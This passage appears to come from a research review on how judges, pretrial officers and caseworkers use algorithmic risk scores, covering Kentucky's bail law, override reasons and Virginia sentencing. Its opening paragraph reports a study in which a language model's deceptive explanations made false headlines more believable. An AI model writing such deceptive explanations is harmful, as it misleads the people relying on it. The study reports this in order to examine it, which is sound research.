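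Valdemar Danry and colleagues, also in 2025, asked 589 people to judge whether news headlines were true. Deceptive explanations from a language model were more persuasive than honest ones, and they increased belief in false headlines more than an incorrect "true" label alone did. The deceptive explanations were less persuasive when participants could see that the logic was faulty.

Neither experiment involved public officials or risk scores, and officials who know a case well may be harder to mislead. Still, Kim's result about sources suggests that any agency that lets a language model write the reasons for a score would benefit from linking each factual claim to the record it came from. An official could then discover that a missed court date belonged to someone else, though the links would be less help in showing that the formula gives missed court dates too much weight.

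## How a written recommendation shifts blame in Kentucky bail decisions

A recommendation that gives officials no new information may still change their decisions by protecting them from blame. Kentucky is a good place to look for this effect because its judges already had risk scores in June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation based on them.

### House Bill 463

Kentucky has scored the risk of arrestees since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. From March 2011 to June 2013, it used a checklist of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. For example, having a pending case added seven points, and having no settled local address added two. A score of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

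Judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of the booking, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, described the defendant and the alleged offence to a judge, who decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line. The officer could tell the judge the risk level, but not the number of points it was based on.

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the number of people behind bars in Kentucky. Reporting the risk level in these phone calls had been optional, but the law now required officers to do it. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge could override this default by giving a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants.

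The default was far more lenient than the judges had been. It recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk cases, which made up about 90% of the total, but before the law judges had granted such release in only 32% of all cases. A cut-off that matched their existing practice would have recommended release for scores below 4. The legislature chose scores below 14, which the risk predictions did not require.

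### Two theories of what a recommendation does

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used the law to test whether a recommendation does anything beyond passing on a prediction. Albright's model describes a judge who wants to avoid public criticism. The judge risks criticism by releasing someone without money bail who then misses court or commits a crime. Money bail is safer. If the defendant pays, gets out and misses court, the judge seems to have been right to be strict, and if the defendant stays in jail, nobody can tell whether release would have gone well. Jailing people still carries some cost for the judge, so the judge sets money bail when:

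p × M > q × D

Here p is the chance that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released without money bail, and M is how bad that outcome would be for the judge. Similarly, q is the chance that a defendant given money bail will stay in jail, and D is how bad jailing someone would be for the judge. The judge sets money bail when p × M is greater than q × D, which means when p is above a threshold of q × D / M.

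Suppose 40% of people with money bail stay in jail, and the judge suffers four times as much from a release that goes wrong as from jailing someone. The threshold for money bail is 0.4 × 1/4, or 10%, so a defendant with a 12% risk gets it.

According to the first theory, a recommendation matters only as information. A judge who already knows that a defendant is a moderate risk learns nothing from a recommendation that applies to every moderate-risk defendant, so the estimate of p stays at 12% and the decision doesn't change. Under the second theory, a recommendation to release lowers M because the judge can say that the legislature wanted this person released. If M falls from 4 to 2.5, the threshold rises to 16%, above the 12% estimate, and the defendant goes home without paying. This theory predicts more leniency for low and moderate-risk defendants and no change for high-risk ones.

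The second theory is close to Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess's model in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, described earlier, in which a mistake hurts more when it goes against the advice. They suggest that the extra pain may come from an institution, for instance through the threat of an audit, or from the decision-maker's own regret. Albright's model instead makes a mistake hurt less when it follows the advice. If a recommendation to release left M at 4 but raised D from 1 to 1.6, the threshold would also rise to 16%, so we can't tell from bail decisions alone which of the two happened. Albright's version seems more plausible for Kentucky, because a judge who defies the advice and jails a harmless person will rarely learn of the mistake.

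McLaughlin and Spiess worry that such preferences make people follow recommendations too readily, and propose withholding the recommendation in some cases. Albright also points out that if judges fear criticism more than is good for the public, a recommendation can bring their decisions closer to what the public needs. Whether it did so in Kentucky depends on how many more missed court dates and crimes one would accept for each person spared money bail.

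### Before and after the law

Albright studied the first bail decision in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013, when the scoring method stayed the same. Under House Bill 463, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

The first test compares the change in low- and moderate-risk cases with the change in high-risk cases over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. The high-risk cases show what would have happened without a recommendation, if nothing else affected the two groups differently.

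Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half (16 to 17 points in the full regression results). The increase was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13. High-risk cases hardly changed.

This test may not isolate the recommendation's effect, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level. If some judges had not heard the risk level before June 2011, part of the 15 points came from the prediction rather than the recommendation.

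Albright's simplest answer comes from defendants whose low risk was obvious. They faced only a misdemeanor charge and scored zero, which means that they had no criminal record, a settled local address and a means of support. Even so, only 66% of them were released without money bail before the law. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 points. Judges could learn little from the score about these defendants, who make up 7% of cases, so the recommendation itself probably caused nearly all of the change for them.

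### Either side of the cut-off

Albright's other method compares defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. Their predicted risks were almost the same, but after June 2011 only those who scored 13 got the recommendation. They were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail.

That gap is larger than the effect of the recommendation alone, because a score of 14 also changed the label from "moderate" to "high", and defendants just above the line were more likely to have an old felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap from the later one, a method called a differences-in-discontinuities design.

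| Gap in release without money bail | Moderate v high risk (13 v 14) | Low v moderate risk (5 v 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law | 6.5 points | 7.9 points |
| After the law | 12.7 points | 9.9 points |
| Difference | 6.2 points | 2.0 points |

The last column adjusts for judges who had not heard the risk level before the law took effect. Low and moderate-risk defendants received the same recommendation, so any growth in the gap between them must have come from greater use of the labels. The earlier gap was 80% of the later one, which suggests that judges already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Albright then calculated that the label could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points at the higher cut-off. The recommendation therefore raised release without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points. That is an increase of 30% to 40%, because only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released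 without money bail.

The exact figures are uncertain. The scoring method changed on 18 March 2011, leaving less than three months of cases from before the law, so the estimates for that period are imprecise. The 2.0-point difference is not statistically significant, which makes the 80% a rough guess. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) put the main estimate at 7.6 points, or almost 50%.

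Albright cites some support from another agency. David Hausman's 2024 study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release from its risk tool. But the agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### How much of the possible change happened

Most of the judges' decisions stayed the same despite the 50% increase in release without money bail. Before the law, judges had denied such release to 69% of low and moderate-risk defendants. All of those decisions conflicted with the new default, so full compliance would have produced a rise of 69 points. The actual rise was 15 points, which means that Kentucky judges gave way in 22% of their disagreements with the lenient recommendation. That is about as often as the Commissioner in Dane County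 (23%) and about twice as often as the judges in Utah (10%).

The same calculation for smaller groups gives very different answers:

| Group | Released without money bail before the law | Largest possible rise | Actual rise | Share of the possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 69 points | 15 points | 22% |
| Misdemeanor charge and a score of 0 | 66% | 34 points | 14.6 points | 43% |
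| Any charge and a score of 0 | 60% | 40 points | 14.8 points | 37% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 82 points | 10.1 points | 12% |
| Cut-off, recommendation alone | 16% | 84 points | 4.6 to 6.2 points | 5% to 7% |

Albright emphasises that the relative increase was largest near the cut-off, at nearly 60% for a score of 13 and 25% for a score of 0. But judges who would otherwise have disagreed with the recommendation followed it three times as often for people with a score of 0 as for people with a score of 13. The threshold model predicts something like this, since a modest rise in the threshold will release more of the people whom the judge already considers fairly safe. A forecaster would be wrong to apply the 50% figure to a court that already releases most people, because a 50% increase on a release rate of 80% would give an impossible 120%.

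### Why another study found so little change

In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier study of the same law, Megan Stevenson used data on more than a million Kentucky cases and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. Release without money bail rose by 63% for low-risk defendants after the law took effect. But judges granted it to only 29% of defendants, when full compliance would have meant 90%, so they ignored the default in over two thirds of the cases it covered. The share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose.

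The two studies agree about the immediate effect on bail decisions. The Intercept, which interviewed Stevenson in 2020, reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points across all defendants. Albright finds a 15-point rise in the 90% of cases with low or moderate risk, or 13.5 points across all cases. Both describe the effect accurately, but Albright calls it a large increase over what judges did before, while Stevenson compares it with what the law recommended.

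Stevenson also measured a different outcome from Albright, who counts the kind of bail a judge set. Many people with money bail pay it and go home. Suppose the law spares 14 defendants in every 100 from money bail, but ten of them would have paid within a day or two. Only four more people in 100 then avoid a longer stay in jail. Kentucky also required the pretrial officer to inform the court if a defendant had not paid within 24 hours, and the judge could then change the terms. So the law could greatly change bail decisions without much reducing the number of people in jail. In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac concluded that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. They reached a similar conclusion about Virginia's sentencing scores.

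Stevenson's 29%, from after the law, is lower than the 32% that Albright found before it. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the papers selected their cases differently and Stevenson followed them for longer.

The longer period matters because more than half of the initial increase had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. If judges at first followed the default in 22% of the cases where they disagreed with it, the rate had fallen to about 11% or less within five years. Albright's data end in June 2013, too early to show most of this decline. Kentucky replaced its checklist with the PSA the following month, which could have made the decline harder to interpret, but The Intercept reports that the switch did not affect how many people the courts released.

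Nobody monitored how judges used the scores or penalised them for ignoring the default. One judge ignored it in the case of Demontez Campbell, whom police in Hardin County arrested for burglary in about 2018. Campbell's score indicated moderate risk, for which the law recommended release without money bail, but the judge set bail at $15,000. Campbell could not pay, spent six months in jail and then pleaded guilty. The Intercept attributes the bail to his moderate rating, but the judge was departing from the law's recommendation for that rating.

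### Why white defendants benefited more

Before the law, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants at low or moderate risk were released without money bail. In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated that the law raised this share by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Judges therefore followed the default in about 25% of the cases where they disagreed with it if the defendant was white, and 13% if the defendant was Black. White defendants were also released without money bail more often than Black defendants with exactly the same score.

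The scores explain only part of the resulting gap. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores, mainly because of missed court dates and past convictions, so fewer of them qualified for the recommendation. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points.

Albright found that most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges in different counties. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the figure was above 30%. Judges in that handful responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different overall response to the law, the racial difference in its effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically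 significant. Some judges may still have followed the recommendation for white defendants and overridden it for Black ones.

Two hypothetical counties have 1,000 defendants each. In the first, 5% of defendants are Black, and the judge becomes 20 points more lenient after the law. In the second, 30% are Black, and the judge becomes 10 points more lenient. Each judge treats Black and white defendants alike, but across the two counties leniency rises by 15.8 points for white defendants and 11.4 points for Black defendants, because most of the Black defendants are in the second county, where the judge changed less.

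Stevenson had found the same pattern, and after she allowed for regional differences, the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention. However, she told The Intercept that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk for white defendants and a higher risk for Black defendants, which suggests bias by individual judges. Albright's result does not rule this out, since a quarter of the difference remained, but such bias can't have been the main cause of the statewide gap.

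It is less clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. On average, a judge whose share of Black defendants was ten percentage points higher raised leniency by about four points less. Albright suggests that the recommendation gave judges less political cover in racially mixed counties, where voters may be harsher about crime. But mixed counties are also more urban, and the link with race was no longer statistically significant once Albright controlled for whether a county was rural, so the cause could be something else about city courts. For an agency that wants to predict who will benefit from a default, how willing and unwilling officials are distributed probably matters more than the average response.

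### How strong is the case for blame?

The Kentucky results make it unlikely that recommendations matter only because they convey predictions. Albright describes the results as consistent with judges changing their decisions to avoid blame, but they do not establish that explanation, and the direct evidence for it is anecdotal. After New York changed its bail laws, judges in New York City routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. After someone out on low bail killed six people, Milwaukee's district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail had not matched the person's risk assessment. A school therapist, worried about overruling an algorithm, asked how anyone could let a person go after "this thing" had rated them high-risk.

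Other explanations predict the same increase in leniency. Many judges may think they ought to follow the legislature's recommendations. The recommendation also created a default, and people often stick with a default even when departing from it takes only a few words on the phone. It may also have given judges some information. They knew that a defendant was a moderate risk but not what percentage that meant, and they could reasonably have inferred from the law that moderate-risk defendants were safer than they had thought. Albright's first theory predicts no change only if judges drew no such inference.

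The blame theory does not easily explain how judges treated defendants with a misdemeanor charge and a score of zero. Judges seem to have little reason to fear a scandal over someone with a home, an income and no criminal record, but they had required money from a third of these defendants. They also changed their decisions more readily for this group than for any other. Habit seems a likelier reason than fear for the original decisions, and a default may be enough to change that habit.

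Elections provide better evidence that fear of criticism affects how judges use recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. We would expect this if overriding harsh advice is riskier for judges near an election. But judges might become harsher toward high-risk defendants before an election even without a recommendation. The finding also concerns recommendations to detain, while Kentucky's recommendation was lenient, so it doesn't show that a recommendation to release protects a judge from angry voters.

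Albright's summary on the Minneapolis Fed's website is more cautious than the 2025 paper. It attributes the results to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and does not mention liability. That wording could refer to blame, a judge's sense of duty, or the small nuisance of giving a reason.

The effect faded, which is also some evidence that blame doesn't fully explain it. In 2016, a judge could still have pointed to the recommendation after a release that went wrong. Perhaps judges found that it protected them less than they had hoped, especially as missed court dates and pretrial crime had risen. But compliance would have declined in much the same way if many judges had at first complied because the rule was new and they expected someone to check, then learned that nobody did.

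## Why officials override scores

Kentucky judges could override the default with only a few words, and they did so in most of the cases where they disagreed with it. Researchers elsewhere have asked officials why they override scores, and one team recorded caseworkers as they made decisions. Officials' accounts may be unreliable, as the pilots' false memories of their instruments suggest, but they show what officials think a score lacks.

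### Goals and facts the score leaves out

A pretrial score usually estimates the chance that someone will miss court or be arrested again, but officials may be worried about a different risk. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Many were pretrial officers, who interview defendants in jail and prepare the report that the judge reads. Several of these officers thought that people with drug addictions were safer in jail than at home. One said that a homeless person who used heroin daily would end up "right back here or dead" if released. Even a perfect prediction of new arrests would not measure that person's risk of dying of an overdose.

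Officials also override scores because of facts that the formula omits. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia, complained that the score didn't account for weapons. Esthappan later watched her detain a defendant with a low score in a battery case that involved an extended gun magazine, which holds more ammunition than a standard one.

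The weapon may have raised Garcia's estimate of the risk or made the possible harm seem worse. Under the threshold model described earlier, a judge who considers a shooting 20 times as bad as an unnecessary detention will detain anyone whose risk is above 1/21, or about 5%. Many people with low-risk scores would be above that threshold. A developer could improve the prediction by adding weapons to the formula, but this wouldn't change how bad judges think a shooting is.

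Garcia also dismissed some high scores. Her example was a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long criminal record had produced a high score. The tools in all four courts already accounted for age, so if she lowered her estimate because of the defendant's age, she may have counted it twice. But she may have thought that another offense like this one would do little harm, which would be a good reason to release someone despite an accurate score.

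### What caseworkers said about the scores

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed meeting transcripts instead of relying on officials' memories. In the meetings, teams of caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of suspected child maltreatment, usually for about 12 minutes each. Randomly chosen teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of removal from home within two years. The county told these teams to look at the score only after an initial discussion and assessment.

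When the score supported the team's decision, the caseworkers noted this and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question it. Mid-range scores frustrated the caseworkers. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. For each score, the screen also showed the percentage of children whom the authorities later removed from their homes, which was under 5% for scores below 9 and 35% for a score of 20. The teams could have chosen a percentage above which they would investigate, but they discussed only the score.

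Ignoring a middling score can be rational. If a score of 12 is about as common among children who are later removed as among other children, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it should hardly change anyone's estimate of a child's chance of removal. Such a score can't help with close cases, which is where the caseworkers wanted help.

When the score contradicted their decision, the caseworkers usually looked for faults in the score. They thought it relied too much on the family's history, gave too much weight to particular risk factors, or missed the family's circumstances. Some of these criticisms were right. The model did not use the current allegation, so a low score was no reason to disregard a child's new injury. But caseworkers also guessed at what the model used. They expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use such records.

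Only two decisions changed, both on reports the team had been ready to close. One child had cuts that might have been scratches, and a caseworker took the doubt seriously because the score was 16. The other report alleged sexual abuse and had a score of 20. That child already had an open case, so the team asked the colleagues handling it to look into the new concerns too.

Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistically significant link between scores and decisions, and take this as confirmation that scores rarely changed anyone's mind. This test adds little, because the estimate is so imprecise that the odds of an investigation could still be about three times as high at a score of 20 as at a score of 1. Even a strong link would not have proved that scores influenced decisions, since the caseworkers and the model both used the family's history. The transcripts are better evidence, though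 they come from one county soon after the tool's launch, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them.

### Doubts about the tool and professional pride

The sentencing tool that Pennsylvania's courts adopted in 2020 has had almost no influence. It calculates a defendant's risk of reconviction but does not show it to the judge. If the risk is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form to suggest that the judge order a background report on the defendant. The state hoped these reports would help judges identify people who could receive an alternative sentence.

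For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people about the tool, including 15 judges. Only two judges said they consulted it regularly, and neither could remember it ever affecting their decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Others did not know where on the form to find it, and one did not believe their county used such a tool, so they phoned a supervising judge during the interview. Pruss had approached 86 judges, and those interested in risk assessment were more likely to agree to talk, so judges in general probably knew even less about the tool.

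The judges had practical reasons for ignoring the suggestion. They already had firm habits about when to order a report, and nearly half thought the reports were not helpful, often because a judge could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might have to spend that time in jail. Earlier versions of the tool had shown judges the score, but the state's sentencing commission removed it after years of public opposition. The pandemic then disrupted the training. The commission's figures show no change in how often judges ordered reports.

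Pennsylvania's near-zero switching rate therefore does not show that these judges would ignore a different score. Most of them said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, and some liked other risk tools. One self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment preferred the county's own tool because it was "shinier and faster". Pruss concludes that distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for ignoring the state's score.

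Professional pride played some part. One judge said they had been "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Nine said that judges don't like anyone telling them what to do, although none of the nine thought this was true of themselves. Seven considered their own sentencing better than that of other judges, and judges commonly thought the tool might help less experienced colleagues. An agency's officials may therefore approve of a score in principle but think it is meant for other people.

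Officials can also stick to their own decisions for reasons other than pride. The Colorado caseworkers rarely changed a decision because of the score, but Eiermann and colleagues found no sign that the caseworkers saw it as a threat to their authority.

### Fear of the visible mistake

Judges in one court that Esthappan studied had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might appear in it the next day. Esthappan argues that judges can suffer politically for ignoring a high risk score but not for ignoring a low one, because unnecessary detentions attract no such publicity.

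One judge cited the score to justify releasing a defendant whom the victim wanted in jail. When a score was politically unhelpful, judges said they were deciding "despite" it and gave a brief reason. Albright's theory is that recommendations in Kentucky protect judges from blame, but this practice suggests that the protection has limits. A recommendation to release may protect a judge in an ordinary theft case, but perhaps not when the charge is so serious that the public wouldn't accept the recommendation as an excuse.

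Pretrial officers had similar fears. One told Riley that they never recommended bond for people accused of sexual offences against children because of "the optics of the charge", even though these defendants often had no criminal record. Another recommended against bond in rape cases and left it to the judge to disagree, so that nobody could blame the pretrial agency for a later rape. Prosecutors at one agency had been blaming officers for the recommendations, so the agency printed a disclaimer on every report saying that a computer had generated the recommendation and that it did not reflect the staff's opinion.

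If this fear were the main influence, officials would switch to follow harsh advice more readily than lenient advice. In the Dane County and Utah trials, the switching rates were higher for lenient advice, although the estimates are rough. One possible reason is that judges restrict the defendants they worry about even without seeing a score, so when they disagree with harsh advice, it is mostly about people they already feel safe releasing.

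### Overrides before the judge sees the case

Some overrides happen before a judge sees any recommendation. A pretrial officer in Virginia can replace the tool's recommendation with a different one and explain why in a short paragraph. State guidelines limit these overrides to 15% of recommendations, but officers can get around the limit by leaving the recommendation unchanged and adding a note about aggravating or mitigating circumstances.

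Officers can also change the score itself, because two of its inputs, employment and history of drug abuse, require judgment. One officer counted defendants as employed if they worked 20 hours a week, while a colleague in the same agency required 30. Another officer told Riley that if a defendant was close to the line between a recommendation for and against release, "I will go back and play with it". The officer changed the answers to see whether the recommendation would change, and sometimes kept the new answers if they seemed legitimate.

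Jail staff can even prevent a score from being calculated. Virginia's tool requires an interview, and officers in one area suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had declined them. Judges may then treat the missing score as a sign that the defendant was uncooperative.

All this makes it harder to measure a tool's influence. Suppose officers reverse the tool's recommendation in 15 cases out of 100, and the judge then follows the officer's version 90% of the time, whether or not the officer has changed it. The court's records will show 90% agreement. But the judge's decision will match the tool's original recommendation in only 78 cases (76.5 of the 85 that officers left alone and 1.5 of the 15 that they reversed). An evaluator who has the original recommendations can find this difference. But if officers adjusted the inputs, the original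 recommendation may not have been recorded.

### Experienced officials and selective adherence

Officials who learned the job without risk scores seem to follow them less. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of a child abuse hotline, compared newer call workers with senior ones who had screened calls before the agency introduced its tool. The newer workers' decisions matched the scores more closely. The senior workers were far more likely to send a report for investigation, even when the score and other details of the case were similar.

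This difference in agreement may not reflect a difference in switching. Workers who investigate many low-scoring reports will agree with the tool less often than their colleagues, even if neither group ever changes a decision because of a score. Newcomers may follow the score, or they may have different habits. Either way, agreement will probably rise as senior staff leave, and child welfare agencies have high staff turnover. An agency could mistake the rise for growing trust in the tool.

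Officials may also follow a score for some people and not for others. In selective adherence, they follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, for instance about an ethnic group. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in three experiments in the Netherlands, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023).

The first experiment tested for automation bias by giving 605 participants the same advice, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also found that people followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert.

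The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. But civil servants might be less prone to selective adherence even in normal times, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

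Their test for automation bias is stricter than Skitka's. People who trust algorithms and experts equally would not show automation bias on it, even if they trust both too much. The result is therefore compatible with people often making errors because they followed wrong advice, and it supports the earlier suggestion that some of what looks like automation bias is a general willingness to take advice.

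Selective adherence is hard to demonstrate in real agencies. Pruss cites Kentucky as an example, but Albright found that most of the racial difference there arose because judges in different counties responded differently to the law. Discretion can also reduce a disparity. Pruss cites research on a child neglect tool in Pennsylvania, where call screeners who departed from the algorithm narrowed the gap it would have created between Black and white children.

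### Are overrides mistakes?

Whether an override is a mistake depends on the goal. Angelova and colleagues studied a mid-Atlantic city where the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, which the researchers call misconduct. This makes the city a good place to judge overrides. They analysed 37,855 cases and 62 judges. Cases went to whichever judge was on duty, so judges working the same kinds of shift saw similar defendants on average.

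Angelova and colleagues could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so they used the differences between judges, whose release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if every defendant had been released.

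They then repeated the calculation for only the defendants with scores below a certain cut-off, to estimate the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released only them. The estimated rate was 13.8% for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing. By moving the cut-off, they could compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants. If a judge's released defendants had a higher misconduct rate than the algorithm's, the judge had chosen less well.

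About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. An estimated 69% also did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random, although the margin of error runs from about 40% to nearly 100%. The misconduct rate among released defendants was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. If these figures are exact, the people in jail were safer on average than the people the judges released, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

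Releasing everyone would still have led to more misconduct in total. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or about 13 of every 100 defendants overall. If the judges had released everyone, nearly 15 of every 100 would have committed misconduct.

The best judges differed from the others in how they used facts outside the formula. The other judges were harsher toward people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, which were weak predictors of risk. They were more lenient toward people with aggravating factors, such as a threat to others, which did predict misconduct. The two groups overrode equally often and at similar risk scores, and they had similar experience, politics and legal training. Former police officers were less likely to be among the best judges.

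The better judges also set money bail less often, and they ordered supervision or conditions related to drugs and alcohol more often. Some of their success may therefore come from conditions that prevented misconduct rather than from better predictions. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

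Weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues found that after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, the judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts. Usually a different judge had released the person arrested. The rate fell by 5.6 points among weaker judges and hardly changed among better ones. It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants. By the fourth shift, release rates were back to normal. Most of the additional people detained were ones the algorithm had recommended releasing, so a vivid example of a release gone wrong can lead to harsh overrides even when it provides almost no information about the next defendant.

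These results do not show that most overrides everywhere are mistakes. Sentencing judges can legitimately consider more than risk, and Virginia judges who were lenient toward young defendants with high scores may have thought the defendants' youth made them less blameworthy. Such decisions cannot be fairly judged by how accurately they predict new crimes.

### Where to expect the most and the least switching

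Officials are most likely to change their decision when they are unsure of it and the score is extreme, as in the two cases that changed in Douglas County. Consistent with this, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that giving child protection supervisors a score in a Northampton County trial increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, but made little difference for those at lower risk. Cases that combine an unsure official with an extreme score may be a small share of the total, however, because officials often recognise an extreme case without help and so already agree with the score.

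Switching rates should be lowest when the score is in the middle of the range, or when the tool recommends release for someone accused of rape, child abuse or a crime with a dangerous weapon. They should also be low when the recommended action seems pointless to the official, as the background reports did to officials in Pennsylvania.

Recent recruits and officials with little time or information are likely to change their decisions most to match a score. One of Esthappan's judges found the score most useful when he had run into court without reading the file. Senior staff who learned to decide without a score are likely to change their decisions least, especially if they see it only after making up their minds. Their resistance isn't evidence that they know better, since experience did not predict which judges in the mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm.

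## What happened to sentencing and bail when courts adopted scores

Virginia's courts have used a sentencing score since 2002, and the state keeps a record of every felony sentence. Those records can show how much a whole court system changed, while interviews and transcripts can only suggest which officials will resist a score. Virginia's judges responded to the score, but they sent about as many people to jail and prison as before.

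### Virginia's tick box

Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from prison or jail. A new sentencing commission designed a risk score to identify the safest of them and launched it statewide in July 2002. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what judges did with it. Many of the details come from their 2019 working paper of the same title, and the later estimates come from their *Online Appendix* (2023).

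The score is for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud who have no violent convictions and whose recommended sentence under the state's guidelines includes jail or prison. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up points for age, gender, employment, marital status and criminal record. If the total is below a cut-off, they tick the box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover page. The alternative is probation or a shorter term in jail for a defendant facing prison, and a sentence without incarceration for one facing jail.

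The tick also affects when judges must explain a sentence. Virginia judges may depart from the guidelines but must explain why in writing, and the tick brings the alternative punishment within the guidelines. A judge can give a low-risk defendant either the usual sentence or the alternative without explanation, but must justify the alternative for anyone without a tick. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges had to give a reason for ignoring a lenient recommendation.

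### Defendants just above and below the cut-off

Stevenson and Doleac used regression discontinuity, comparing defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, much as Albright did in Kentucky. Sentences normally rise gradually with the score, so the tick probably caused any jump at the cut-off.

The method fails if staff adjust their answers to move people across the cutoff, as some pretrial officers in Virginia admitted doing with a different tool. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign of this. Defendants on either side of the cutoff were similar in age, race, gender, criminal record and recommended sentence.

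Defendants just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The 23% figure is sensitive to how researchers treat people who served no time. Stevenson and Doleac report a gap of 1.75 months, when the average sentence was 10.7 months. The true gap could plausibly be from a few days to more than three months.

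Judges diverted only 44% of defendants with a tick recommending diversion, and 16% of those without one. The 44% includes people whom judges would have diverted anyway, and the 6-point jump suggests that they were the majority. If judges would otherwise have incarcerated about 80% of defendants near the cut-off, the tick changed the decision for roughly 8% of those they would have incarcerated, close to the 5% to 7% at the Kentucky cut-off. This leaves out defendants who got a short jail term instead of prison, so the tick probably changed somewhat more decisions than that.

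The recommendation seems to have had a larger effect in a separate study of over 50,000 Virginia convictions, described in Tulane University's press release *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*. The recommendation raised the likelihood of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. The two studies' estimates may still be similar. If 30% of drug defendants would have avoided incarceration without a recommendation, a 16% increase would add about 5 percentage points.

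The press release also compares reoffending rates among people recommended for an alternative to incarceration. About 14% of those who received one reoffended, compared with nearly 26% of those whom the judge incarcerated. Yi-Jen Ho, who led the study, concludes that following the tool reduces reoffending. But judges presumably incarcerated the people who worried them most, and those people might have reoffended more often whatever their sentence.

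### Why incarceration did not fall

A jump at the cut-off doesn't show which group's treatment changed. Suppose judges used to incarcerate 80% of defendants on both sides. After the tool arrives, a 6-point jump could mean that they incarcerate 74% of those with a tick and still 80% of those without one, which would lower the total. It could also mean that they incarcerate 77% and 83% respectively, which would leave the total unchanged if the two groups are equally large.

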